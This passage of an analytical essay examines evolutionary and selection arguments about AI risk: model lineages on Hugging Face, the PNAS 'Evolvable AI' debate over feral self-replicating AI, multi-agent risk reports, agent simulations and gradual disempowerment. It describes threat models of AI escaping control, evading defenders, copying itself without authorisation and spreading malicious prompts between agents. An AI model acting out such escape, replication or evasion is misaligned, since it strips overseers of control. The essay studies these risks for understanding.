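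To measure inheritance, Laufer and colleagues treated the text of each model's record as its DNA and compared these texts between models. A record lists such things as the model's licence, its task and the languages it supports. Their main measure counts the terms in each record, gives more weight to rare terms, and scores the overlap between two records from 0 to 1. They limited this comparison to fine-tuned models because quantized models and adapters seldom have descendants.

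Members of the same family were much more alike than models chosen at random, as retention requires. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent were more like each other than like the parent. Random copying errors would produce the opposite pattern. Suppose a parent has ten traits and each child changes two of them at random. Each child shares eight traits with its parent, but two siblings share only about six. If every child instead changes the same two traits in the same way, siblings share all ten traits, but each still shares only eight with the parent. The researchers therefore concluded that mutation is fast and directed.

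Record-keeping may explain part of this result. A fine-tuned model's record includes a tag naming its parent, so siblings share a tag that the parent lacks. The same software may also have filled in parts of the siblings' documentation automatically.

The study also followed individual traits from parent to child:

| Trait | How often or how much it changes | Direction of change |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | 15% of children have a different licence from their parent | From restrictive or commercial licences to permissive ones, or to "copyleft" ones that require derivatives to stay open |
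| Languages | Children support far fewer languages | Towards English only |
| Documentation | The parent's is about twice as long | Towards short, automatically generated text |
| Task | 23% of children have a different task | From extracting features, through translating and generating text, to classification |

The licence result surprised the researchers because some of these changes may break the terms of the parent model's licence. Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on a modified version to include the same agreement, yet when the licence of a Gemma model changes, it most often becomes one of two permissive licences without that requirement. The changes were also consistent enough that Laufer and colleagues could rank the 20 most common licences so that 84% of all changes went down the ranking. If the changes had gone in random directions, only about half could have done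 so.

In the Price equation, all of these drifts belong to the second term, which measures change between a parent and its copies. Imagine 100 models with restrictive licences, each with one child. If 15 of the children have permissive licences, the permissive share rises from zero to 15% in one generation, although no model has left more offspring than any other. Laufer and colleagues attribute the drifts to "environmental pressures" such as demand for products in English. That is plausible, but this pressure acts on what people change when they adapt a model and need not affect which models have the most offspring.

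Evidence for differential fitness is therefore less complete than evidence for variation and retention. Some models clearly leave many more descendants than others, and adoption of open models in 2025 was "brutally concentrated", according to the newsletter Interconnects. But a model may have many offspring because its developer is famous. A better test would compare siblings, which share a parent and its reputation, to see whether those with a particular trait have more offspring of their own. The Hugging Face data would allow this test for licences and languages but not for flattery or deception, because they record what uploaders say about a model, not how it behaves.

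Laufer and colleagues took their approach from ecology and genetics. They cite the biologist William Hamilton on kin selection, but not Hendrycks or Critch. Like *Moloch's Bargain*, which appeared two months later, their study provided evidence about the premises of the selection argument without drawing on the work of the people who had revived it.

### "Evolvable AI"

Open weights became part of the dispute over domestication in April 2026, when the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published "Evolvable AI". Viktor Müller, who studies the evolution of viruses, wrote it with the AI researcher Luc Steels and the evolutionary biologist Eörs Szathmáry. The abstract, as reprinted by The Living Library, distinguishes two scenarios. In the "breeder" scenario, people decide what counts as success and control which AIs reproduce. In the "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises from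 an open environment and people gradually lose control. Boudry and Friederich had already made much the same distinction between domesticated and feral AI.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry base their warning about ecosystems partly on decades of experiments with digital evolution. In one experiment, Tierra, small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Nobody chooses which programs survive, and some evolve into parasites that exploit others. They conclude that selfish replication reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even among very simple programs.

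These experiments help fill a gap in Hendrycks's argument, which relied on plausible examples to get from AIs that spread at our expense to AIs that actively work against us. They also suggest that the danger doesn't depend on great intelligence. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement of the paper from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, points out that the rabies virus manipulates mammals without any intelligence. But Tierra's programs could copy themselves from the start, so the experiments show what may happen after people lose control of reproduction but little about how likely that loss is.

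The PNAS paper also argues that breeding is less safe for AI than it was for animals. Farmers selected cattle for milk and maize for large ears, and neither trait made the breeding harder to control. Developers select AIs for cognitive ability, the trait that lets people control other species.

AI could also evolve faster than animals. Bacteria that swap genes can acquire resistance to an antibiotic without waiting for the right mutation. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) suggests that an AI might similarly work out which ability it needs in order to spread, then find code for it online and add it. People already do something like this when they merge models, though Laufer and colleagues found merges much rarer than other ways of making a new model. DeepSeek's six small models, which got their parameters from one family and their reasoning from another, are a closer match, but in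 both cases people decided what to transfer.

The paper warns that evolvable AI could bring about a new "major transition in evolution". Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith used this term in a 1995 book for the few events that changed how living things store and pass on information, such as the move from RNA to DNA. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* distinguishes the transitions that also created a new kind of individual on which selection can act, as when single cells became parts of a multicellular body.

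Müller and his co-authors see signs of a major transition in the growing complexity of AI and in teams of agents that blur what counts as a single AI. Open Forum replies that similar changes happen on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution, so they aren't yet evidence of one. Whether a transition is under way matters little for the immediate risk, because a feral AI could do a great deal of damage without being a new kind of individual.

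The three want to restrict replication, treat variants of a model as genetic material, and change the conditions so that deceptive AIs don't prosper. Above all, they want reproduction to stay under central human control that is "absolute and complete". This is hard to reconcile with open weights, because a government could forbid new releases but can't recall the millions of copies that people have already downloaded.

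In selection arguments, control must be complete because imperfect control favours whatever escapes it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Suppose a self-copying AI makes three copies of itself each round and defenders destroy 70% of them. Each AI then leaves 0.9 surviving copies on average, so the population shrinks. If defenders destroy only 60% of the copies of a harder-to-detect variant, each leaves 1.2 and the variant spreads. If there are 1,000 ordinary AIs and 10 of the variant at the start, after thirty rounds there are about 42 ordinary ones and nearly 2,400 of the variant. Without the variant, destroying 70% would have been enough. Vaccination eradicated smallpox without reaching everyone, because no strain of the virus could evade the vaccine. The need for complete control therefore depends on whether evasive variants can arise, and an AI that can write code seems more likely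 to produce them than smallpox was.

### Boudry's reply

Boudry answered in May 2026 that feral AI is further off than the paper suggests. One of the paper's main examples of AI development moving towards an ecosystem was the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that repeatedly rewrites its own coding agents and keeps an archive of the results. Boudry pointed out that the agents reproduce according to their scores on two coding tests that people chose, and that none reproduce outside the experiment. He also disputed that more capable AI is harder to control, since chess programs far surpass any human player and are no harder to control than they were decades ago. But chess programs only play chess, so they have had no opportunity to resist control.

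The PNAS paper had objected that Boudry and Friederich assumed centralised control. It argued that open-weight models are easy to copy and that many users, hobbyists and competitors decide which variants succeed, which "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry replied that thousands of people with different tastes are still breeders, as medieval farmers were when they produced crop varieties and dog breeds without a central plan. He added that breeders' different aims should make AIs less likely to all evolve in one direction, just as dogs have become both poodles and huskies.

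The Hugging Face study gives some reason to doubt this last point. Thousands of people adapted models independently, yet the licences, languages and documentation mostly changed in the same direction. People who share a market or use the same tools can push a trait the same way without coordinating. The traits in the study are fairly harmless, but if most users like a moderate amount of flattery, having many different people adapt the models will not prevent flattery from spreading.

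Boudry thinks some AIs will probably go feral eventually, either by accident or because someone releases them. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe. He also notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. That comparison is reassuring only while AIs depend on people, because a parasite that kills all its hosts usually dies with them, but an AI that could maintain its own computers would not. Boudry makes an exception for an AI that improves too fast for defenders to respond, which he considers very implausible. Six months later, however, many forecasts shifted toward faster AI progress.

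PNAS then published a short commentary by Boudry and a reply from the original authors. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argued that breeders of complex AIs can judge them only by their behaviour and so may miss rare failures. They also cited tests in which AI systems copied themselves without authorisation, but accepted that this ability was not yet a product of evolution. They found it alarming that Hendrycks's intuitions about the danger agreed with their own, but this agreement adds little evidence because they had read and cited his paper.

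In July, Boudry responded in *What Does AI Want?* with his earlier point about breeders who knew nothing of genetics. But rare failures matter more in software than in dog breeding, because every exact copy of a model has the same flaws, while a dog's hidden defect affects only that dog and perhaps its descendants. A flaw that appears once in 10,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of escaping a test of 1,000.

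The two sides disagree more about timing than about policy. Boudry objected to the precautionary principle that Müller and colleagues relied on because it tends to ignore the benefits lost by restricting a technology. But he supported their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents.

### Whether people still breed open-weight models

The usual test of domestication is whether humans control an animal's reproduction. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* points out that even house cats are only partly domesticated by this test, because most roam unsupervised and choose their own mates.

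By the same test, people still breed nearly all open-weight models. Companies such as Moonshot and Amazon decide which large models to train, other people decide which to adapt, and users decide which to run. Even a model altered to help with cyberattacks has descendants because somebody wants that ability. The largest models also need expensive hardware, so a copy that nobody wants to run will usually sit unused on a disk.

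Nobody can cull dangerous open-weight models the way breeders culled aggressive dogs. If one person trains an open-weight model to be aggressive, other developers can refuse to use it, but they can't remove the copies. Boudry is right that this isn't blind selection. But the strongest reason to find domestication reassuring was that someone could stop a dangerous line from breeding, and developers have much less of that control over open-weight models than over ChatGPT.

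Regulators would need a way to tell when breeding has given way to something else. In a letter to PNAS, Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, proposed checking for five properties:

- The system can create copies or new instances of itself.
- Its changes persist in later versions, for example in prompts, memories, code or adapters.
- Something generates variation, such as fine-tuning or self-modification.
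- Some variants do better than others, whether through test scores, popularity or avoiding detection.
- The system can act on the outside world, for example through a browser or cloud computing.

Open-weight models already have persistent changes, variation and unequal success, and many agents built on them can use browsers and write code. In ordinary use, however, they don't reproduce without a person's decision. Rana and Singh count creating new instances towards this property, but that is a weak test because agents routinely start other agents on a user's behalf. Those helpers usually stop when the task ends, and they leave no descendants.

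Boudry's example of the Darwin Gödel Machine suggests how human control could weaken before it is lost entirely. People chose the system's tests but did not examine every agent before it produced new ones. If developers let similar systems automatically adapt models, test them and publish the best performers, people would still choose the tests but would know less and less about the models being selected. About 30% of the derivative models in the Hugging Face study had documentation containing phrases such as "automatically generated". This shows that many people had stopped writing the documentation, but it is not evidence that they had stopped choosing the models.

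A clearer sign would be a line of AIs that kept multiplying after the person who started it had stopped paying for the computers or had tried to delete it. A single escape would show poor security, but to show evolution, investigators would need samples from different dates, much as virologists sequence a virus throughout an epidemic. If later copies were better at finding computing power or avoiding removal, and nobody had made those changes, natural selection would have replaced deliberate breeding by people.

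Rana and Singh want developers of high-impact agents to keep records of each system's ancestry, with digitally signed variants that the developer can revoke. Such records would make the samples much easier to interpret, but they would not cover unregistered AIs, and a feral AI has no reason to disclose its parent model. The first evidence would more likely come from cloud companies that noticed accounts with no identifiable owner, or from security firms that kept finding altered copies of the same model on machines whose owners had never installed it.

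## The 2025 report on multi-agent risks

AIs that multiply against their owners' wishes are still mostly hypothetical, but companies and individuals already use large numbers of ordinary AI agents, which are systems that plan and act in several steps, for example by searching the web, writing code or buying something. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) examined what could go wrong when many agents interact. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation involving AI, published it in February 2025. The report has 44 authors from universities, nonprofits and AI companies.

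The report predicted that agents would multiply because systems that act without waiting for people have a competitive advantage, and a developer can spread the cost of training one model over millions of copies. At the time, groups of advanced agents were "still relatively rare".

The report describes three kinds of failure. Agents with the same goal may fail to work together (miscoordination), agents with different goals may fight (conflict), and agents may cooperate when people don't want them to (collusion), as when sellers fix prices. Seven risk factors can contribute to these failures:

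- Information asymmetries: agents know different things, which can lead to deception and failed bargains.
- Network effects: a small change in who deals with whom can alter how the whole group behaves.
- Selection pressures: training, and people's choices about which agents to use, favour harmful behaviour.
- Destabilising dynamics: agents react to one another in a runaway loop, as trading algorithms did in 2010 when US shares lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes.
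- Commitment and trust: agents can't make credible promises, or they make credible threats.
- Emergent agency: a group acquires abilities or goals that none of its members has.
- Multi-agent security: attackers exploit the connections between agents.

### What selects, and what it selects

The report devotes about four of its roughly fifty pages to selection. Hammond and colleagues compare training to the growth of a single organism. They compare developers', consumers' and regulators' decisions about which models to use, copy or ban to the forces that determine which organisms survive. Selection through these decisions counts as domestication under Boudry and Friederich's test.

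But Hammond and colleagues also call training the most salient selection pressure on today's leading systems, and say that developers and users replacing one system with another could matter more later. Their use of "selection" for training is looser than Lewontin's, because training alone does not make more copies of a model.

The report divides the traits that selection might favour into dispositions, such as vengefulness or dishonesty, and capabilities. Harmful dispositions could spread if an agent's survival depends on how well it does relative to its rivals rather than on how well it does in absolute terms. Suppose an agent can spend 1 unit of wealth to destroy 3 of a rival's. This hurts the agent if only its own wealth matters, but if it has to beat that one rival, it gains 2 units on them.

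This advantage shrinks as the number of rivals grows. Against three rivals, the attack lowers their average wealth by 1, which only offsets its cost to the attacker. Against 99, it lowers the average by about 0.03. Such spite therefore puts the attacker ahead in small contests, such as an auction with two bidders. Mass deployment would encourage it only if agents mostly met in small contests and people copied the winners.

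Agents can also inherit harmful dispositions from human writing rather than acquire them through selection. One example is the habit of treating every negotiation as a fight over a fixed sum. Sycophancy appears only in a footnote in the report, though two months later it became the best-documented example of selection by users.

The report's examples of harmful capabilities come from training. In one experiment, agents playing hide-and-seek learned to use tools as each side adapted to the other. In another, an agent learned to manipulate others through a shared communication channel. These results show that agents can learn unplanned skills through competition, but not that agents with those skills leave more copies of themselves. Only one of the experiments described in detail had a population in which some agents survived and others did not.

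### Ten generations of donors

In that experiment, described in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), 12 agents play a donor game, each starting with 10 units. In every round the agents pair off, and one may give units to the other, which receives double the amount. If no agent gives anything, they all finish with 10 units. If every donor gives everything, average wealth rises to 15 in the first round and doubles in each of the remaining 11, reaching 30,720.

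No two agents meet twice, so a donor can't expect its partner to return the favor. Generosity benefits a donor only if later partners reward it. To make this possible, each donor learns what its partner gave in the previous round, what the recipient of that gift had given before, and so on, going back up to three rounds. After 12 rounds the richer half survives. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, write their own strategies, and join the next generation. Each run lasts ten generations, and Vallinder and Hughes did five runs with each of three models.

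Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's populations became more cooperative on average, and they succeeded in just three of the five runs. GPT-4o's populations became slightly poorer over the generations in all five. Gemini 1.5 Flash's results fell between the two, and several of its runs looked promising but then collapsed. When donors could also spend resources to punish, Claude's populations grew richer, but Gemini's punished in 14% of encounters and grew poorer.

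The flattering assistants in the earlier example had a constant 1.2-fold advantage, but in the donor game the advantage of generosity depends on how many others reward it. Similar populations can therefore end up with very different levels of cooperation. In Claude's three successful runs, the first generation gave away 50% to 54% of its wealth on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the two failed runs. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that cooperation collapses below some threshold, though five runs are too few to establish one.

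In these results, GPT-4o's populations cooperated least and two of Claude's runs failed. Hammond and colleagues misreport them, writing that Gemini's populations cooperated least and that Claude's cooperated at a steady 80–90%. Edward Hughes co-wrote both works.

Selection may not have caused much of the change. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. In the Price equation, these differences belong to the second term, which measures change during copying. The agents were also told that the best-performing half would survive, so they could plan for this selection.

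### A market that bankrupts the careful

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* describes an experiment that avoids both problems. Twenty agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered arithmetic questions involving five-digit numbers for 25 rounds. They differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions each receives. Nobody told them how the market paid or how well they were doing, and they had no memory. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one whose prompt was a rewritten version of one of the five most profitable survivors' prompts.

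Each agent started with 1,000 units and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer brought a fine of 500, so an agent needed to be right 80% of the time to break even. In the other, there were no fines, but agents paid 1 unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. Agents at first used an average of 309 tokens per question. At that rate, an agent would lose 209 units a round and go bankrupt in the fifth round.

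Averaged over ten runs of each market, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% where errors were costly. Where writing was costly, accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, and agents wrote about half as much. The model needs to write out its working to get such sums right, so selection for brevity also lowered accuracy. One late prompt began "You are a silent calculator". In eight of the ten runs, every surviving agent descended from a single founder.

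A third set of runs removed and copied agents at random, which left variation and inheritance but no selection. Accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. That could be chance, but rewriting may itself tend to produce more careful prompts. If so, selection doesn't explain all of the rise to 94%. The fall to 10% is better evidence of selection, because it happened despite any such tendency.

The experiment's result also depends heavily on how customers behave. Customers in the market where accuracy fell paid full price for wrong answers, but real customers would leave if they checked. The result applies best to work that people can't or don't check, such as a long summary of documents they haven't read.

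### Whether aggression wins

*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) tested four newer models in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Each model wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies in response to three styles of prompt. Populations of 12 agents using these strategies then evolved by the Moran process until only one type was left.

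When the three types started out equally common, the cooperative type won most often in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, and the neutral type in the other two. Selection worked against aggressive agents, which took over in 2% to 27% of runs, below the 33% expected by chance.

The most alarming result is that aggressive agents took over in up to 77% of runs when they made up eight of the original 12 agents and a tenth of all moves were flipped at random. Without selection, they would still take over in 67% of such runs, because a type's chance of winning by luck alone equals its initial share. In nine of the 12 combinations, they took over less often than they would have by luck alone.

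Zúñiga Bolívar notes that a larger study by Willis and colleagues, with hundreds of agents, found that newer models made outcomes worse for society as a whole. Rankings of companies' models are also unstable, and a model's cooperativeness in one game is evidently a poor guide to its behaviour in another. OpenAI's model did worst in the donor game, but its successor was the most cooperative of the four in the prisoner's dilemma.

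All three simulations leave out the customers, developers and regulators who would normally respond to bad behaviour by complaining, retraining the agents or banning them, so the experiments show how strong selection is without correction. Nearly every agent in a population also runs on the same model, whereas in practice a dissatisfied company can switch to a different one. The models' training data probably included a great deal about the prisoner's dilemma and much less about the disputes that agents will have over invoices or delivery dates. Agents in the simulations inherit only short written strategies or prompts, which people can read and edit far more easily than a model's trained parameters.

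### An agenda older than the agents

Research on cooperation among AIs began well before companies deployed agents in large numbers. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, proposed it as a field in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), which they first drafted in August 2019. They argued that AI research had concentrated too much on games such as chess, Go and two-player poker, where one side's gain is the other's loss. About 10–15% of machine-learning papers' citations to multi-agent research were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics.

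They gave two main reasons to start then. Machine learning had improved enough to make the problems approachable, and early norms and protocols can be hard to change once many systems rely on them. They wrote about evolution mostly as the source of cooperation in nature, and did not give selection its own section. They also took agents' preferences as given, while selection arguments are attempts to predict which preferences will spread.

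The Cooperative AI Foundation announced its launch in May 2021 with a $15 million commitment from the Center on Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit. Lewis Hammond became its research director. In his talk *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* on 9 December 2023, Hammond (2023) described a report in progress with the same failure modes and nearly the same risk factors as the published version. The risk factors already included selection pressures. He said "we haven't seen so many" advanced multi-agent systems yet.

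When the Cooperative AI Foundation announced the report in *New Report*, it conceded that most of the dynamics described "have not yet emerged", so deployment can't have started this research. The early history fits the attention explanation better, since a small, overlapping group had an agenda and then a funder before there were many agents to observe. Hughes, for example, helped write the 2020 agenda, the donor-game study and the 2025 report.

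Selection became a separate topic sometime between the 2020 agenda and Hammond's talk, which came nine months after Hendrycks's paper. Hendrycks may have had some influence, but the report cites him as only one of four sources for the claim that competition can favour aggressive traits. The report draws more widely on evolutionary game theory and research into how culture evolves.

### Agents in the field

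By 2026 there were many agents to observe. Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site for AI agents, opened in late January and reported more than 1.5 million sign-ups by 2 February, according to *Let There Be Claws* (2026). *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) puts the number of registered agents at over two million. But *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) reports that security researchers traced the first 1.5 million to only about 17,000 people, or nearly 90 agents per person.

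*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 of these agents for a month. The agents responded strongly to social rewards, and those in each community converged on its norms and enforced them. Success was also unequal. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes.

Upvotes go to posts, and an upvoted agent doesn't leave more copies of itself, so selection among agents may be weaker here than it looks. When an agent changes its posts to win approval, the change happens within that agent. Evidence of selection among agents would have to show that owners copied the instructions of popular agents or shut down unpopular ones. Researchers also disagree about how to interpret the posts. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) asks whether the agents are socialising in any meaningful sense or only performing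 it.

Businesses used agents more cautiously. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in fields such as insurance, finance and online retail, and found in mid-2026 that deliberate coordination among several agents "is rare". Coding tools were the main exception, because they start helper agents to work on parts of a task in parallel. Elsewhere, one agent typically just passed a customer's question to another.

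That limits the evidence for conflict and collusion, which require agents to interact. It matters less for selection, because a customer-service agent can spread from company to company without interacting with a competing agent. But Reid and colleagues' consultations don't show which agents companies kept, which they dropped, or why.

People are also losing some control over the environment agents work in. Reid and colleagues cite a UK AI Security Institute study of tools for agents, such as database connections. The share of newly listed tools with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. People may still have requested most of those tools, but agents increasingly produce the variants that other agents choose from.

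Agents can also spread instructions. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Lee and Tiwari in which each agent that read a malicious prompt passed it on to others. If the number of infected agents doubles each round, one infection reaches a million agents in 20 rounds. Such a prompt is closer to a feral replicator than the agents are, because it spreads without any owner choosing to copy it.

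Imperfect copying could then supply the variation. In another of the report's experiments, GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles. After eight rewrites, the share of factual questions it could answer correctly from the text had fallen from about 96% to under 60%. If agents paraphrase malicious instructions in the same way, most versions will probably stop working, but any that survive paraphrasing better will spread further. Reid and colleagues report real attacks through instructions hidden in agents' add-ons, but no case of such instructions evolving.

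### Governments take notice

In his 2023 talk, Hammond said he and his colleagues were about to propose multi-agent tests to the UK's new AI Safety Institute. Most of the visible uptake came later, as companies began using agents. In July 2025, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues warned in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources supported their work, which covered only agents within one organisation and did not include selection among its six main failure modes.

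The department then funded the August 2026 report, which extends the analysis to agents from different organisations and to the open internet. It describes "adaptation pressures" that push agents towards whatever strategies perform well, and lists unauthorised replication among the possible failures. A disclaimer says that publication does not commit the government to any action. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* on governing such systems came out of a 2026 workshop with the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington.

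This order of events suggests that deployment helped an existing argument reach officials. Deployment also confirmed the premise that there would be many agents, but it has not yet shown that harmful agents outcompete the rest.

The August 2026 report also covers how agents can be corrected. A company can restrict or shut down its own agents, and companies that share a marketplace can agree on rules for theirs. On the open internet, Reid and colleagues found no central body able to issue identities to agents or enforce a shutdown across them. They suggest tying each agent to an identifiable person and monitoring whole populations for problems, but the infrastructure for this monitoring doesn't yet exist. Nobody can therefore act as a breeder for the whole population, as individual owners can for their own agents.

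## The 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argued that people could lose control of their own institutions even if every AI had an owner and followed instructions. They described a gradual loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state, without a sudden takeover. They released the paper in January 2025 and published it later that year as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

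"Gradual Disempowerment" begins with the question of why institutions such as economies and states serve people as well as they do. People steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on human work and thought, which limits how badly they can treat people and still function. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has always existed. If AI does most of the work better, economies and states could keep growing while people do badly. Decision-makers at every level would face pressure to replace humans, and according to the paper's lay summary, those who resist "will eventually be displaced by those who do not".

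### Where the argument needs selection

That last claim is a selection argument, and it applies most directly to companies, as in Critch's production web. So far, data on business adoption show many companies switching to AI but few being displaced.

The argument about the state is mostly about incentives. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to give its citizens a say, because it no longer needs their labour. This would also be true of a world government with no rivals. Selection matters only if a government wants to keep listening to its citizens, because it might then fall behind less scrupulous countries, as Bostrom warned in 2004.

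Lobbying doesn't require selection either. Companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to change laws and public opinion, making it easier to replace more people. Kulveit and colleagues rely heavily on such links between the economy, politics and culture to explain why people might fail to stop the process even if they saw it coming.

Culture comes closest to meeting the Lewontin conditions. Beliefs and customs vary, people pass them on, and some spread faster than others. Until now, a belief that made its followers unproductive has also weakened the community that held it. Davidson, who built the compute-centric model of takeoff, thought this was one of the paper's best points, because this constraint on beliefs disappears once a community no longer depends on its members' work.

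Suppose a belief attracts 10% more converts per generation than its rivals but makes its followers' communities 20% poorer, and a community that is 20% poorer supports 20% fewer people. Relative to everyone else, its followers multiply by 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88 each generation, so their numbers fall by about 72% over ten generations. If AI does the work and the followers live as well as anyone else, they multiply by 1.1 each generation and are about 2.6 times as numerous after ten. The belief is no more persuasive than before, but holding it now covaries positively with leaving successors, where before it covaried negatively.

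In all these cases, selection acts on companies, states or beliefs rather than AIs, so the argument doesn't depend on Hendrycks's premise that selection makes AIs selfish. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz points out that the AIs need not be misaligned, disobey anyone, revolt or collude. Boudry and Friederich's objection that people breed AIs for obedience does little to weaken this argument, because a company replacing its staff with AIs would want obedient ones.

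### Analogy and data

The paper's best-known historical evidence concerns rentier states, whose governments are funded by oil or other natural resources rather than by taxes on their citizens' work. Many of these states give their citizens little political power. The comparison supports the argument about the state but is little evidence about selection, because it concerns how governments treat their citizens, not which governments survive. The pattern also has exceptions such as Norway, which was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Mowshowitz doubts that taxes are the crucial link. He thinks people have influence mainly because they can strike, rebel or refuse to work, and he expects AI to take that power away too.

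Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that new technology has usually left people better off, which is historical evidence against their concern. They answer that people remained necessary throughout. If so, the effects of past technologies can't show what happens when people are no longer needed, and neither this record nor the worrying analogy settles the matter.

The paper contains much less evidence about AI itself. One reader on the forum LessWrong cited rentier states as an example of the empirical support it did offer and asked for more. The paper's research priorities include distinguishing helpful uses of AI from those that displace human influence, and finding the point beyond which that influence is hard to recover. In June 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* still called for a formal framework to define gradual disempowerment clearly.

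### Would aligned AIs prevent it?

The LessWrong discussion soon returned to the dispute between Christiano and Critch. Sceptics argued again that AIs that really serve their users would warn them of the danger, and one commenter added that the AIs could also help people find new ways to reach agreements.

Kulveit replied that people's values conflict, and that an AI working out their consequences could reach almost any conclusion. A man might want, for example, both a long and prosperous life and for nobody to question his beliefs. An AI that respects the second wish may have to stay silent while he ruins his chances of the first. Another commenter pointed out that developers could build AIs that prioritize the wishes people would endorse on reflection. But the developers would then be deciding which wishes count, and the AI would be steering its users rather than following them. Kulveit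 conceded that existing AIs handle such conflicts in ways that sometimes seem surprisingly sane.

Even if most people ignored good advice, those who took it might keep their share of control. A commenter who borrowed this reasoning from Christiano worked out that if only 1% of people listened, human control over the future would shrink once, by a factor of 100, instead of vanishing. This is also a selection argument, but here selection favours people who use AI wisely. It assumes those people can keep their property and political rights while everyone else loses influence.

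### Would owners keep control?

People who lost their jobs wouldn't necessarily be powerless, because some of them would own the companies and the AIs. Mowshowitz, who reports that Cowen made a version of this objection, replied that many people will choose to let AIs act autonomously because supervision slows them down, and that owners who insist on supervision will lose to those who don't.

Davidson worked through the economics in rough notes on the paper. If AIs earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AIs do earn wages, developers can copy AIs until those wages fall to the cost of running them, much as Hanson expected for uploads. Governments could also tax the AIs' income at more than 50% and give the money to people. An owner can stay competitive by telling an AI to make as much money as possible without checking in, and still keep the money. Competition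 therefore favours less supervision, but it doesn't obviously favour AIs that own property.

One of the paper's authors answered a similar objection on LessWrong by saying he had little idea what his own shares were doing, and that many chief executives don't understand most of what happens in their companies. The critic replied that shareholders rarely understand the details now, but companies mostly serve them anyway. He expected a world of very rich shareholders, dictators or corrupt politicians, and asked for a concrete story in which even they lost control. The author agreed with much of this but thought serious disempowerment was possible without a war or a takeover. He expected one of the critic's assumptions, that AIs would have no legal rights, to fail first.

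Power concentrated among a few humans would still be a disaster for everyone else, but it would weaken the selection argument. A few dozen people running the leading countries and AI companies could negotiate with one another, as Shulman had said the major powers in Critch's story could. They would also be too few for selection to work reliably.

### Davidson's assessment

Davidson concluded that gradual disempowerment is a useful way to look at misalignment and concentration of power, but not an important separate risk. He guessed that a future in which developers solve technical alignment but *all* humans still lose power is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

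He also thought that cultural selection might protect people. AIs may produce most of the culture, but people will still choose what to watch and read as long as they have the money. People exploited by AI will visibly do badly and lose status, and others will copy the people who do well. That would partly restore the link between how well a belief spreads and how it affects the people who hold it. The protection is weakest when the harm looks like success, as when an assistant makes its user confident and popular but wrong.

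Because the process is gradual, Davidson suggested leaving most of the work until later, when people will understand the problem better and have more capable AIs to help. But Mowshowitz thinks "gradual" could mean only a few years, and that people could lose any realistic chance of recovery well before the worst effects appear.

Davidson then tried to make the strongest case for the opposite view. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies, hundreds of firms that adapt their models, and AIs that don't seek power but quietly pursue aims of their own. To keep up, people must use AIs that give them less than 1% of the value the AIs create. Most people adopt beliefs that excuse this, such as the idea that AIs deserve to inherit the world. Those who object use AI less and start fewer companies, so their share of the economy shrinks.

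This version relies on selection far more than Davidson's main objections do, and he found it more convincing than he had expected. He still thought such a large cultural change was unlikely, because radical changes often happen as older generations die, which he did not expect in this future.

Some of the paper's supporters see the danger of a takeover as a reason to study gradual disempowerment. The author who replied on LessWrong said he was interested in it partly because it makes a takeover more likely, just as racing does. One commenter put the chance of gradual disempowerment or extreme concentration of power at about 40%, and the chance of a direct takeover by scheming AIs at 10%. David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper and a professor at the University of Toronto, told Robert Wiblin in August 2025 that there was a 70–80% chance of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much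 of what humanity values. These estimates are for different events, so they can't be compared with Davidson's.

### Measuring disempowerment in conversations

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences, accepted the work as a position paper in 2025. The careers charity 80,000 Hours published a profile of the problem, titled *Gradual disempowerment*. In it, the charity says it is very uncertain how likely the problem is and includes the objection that the problem might be solved by default.

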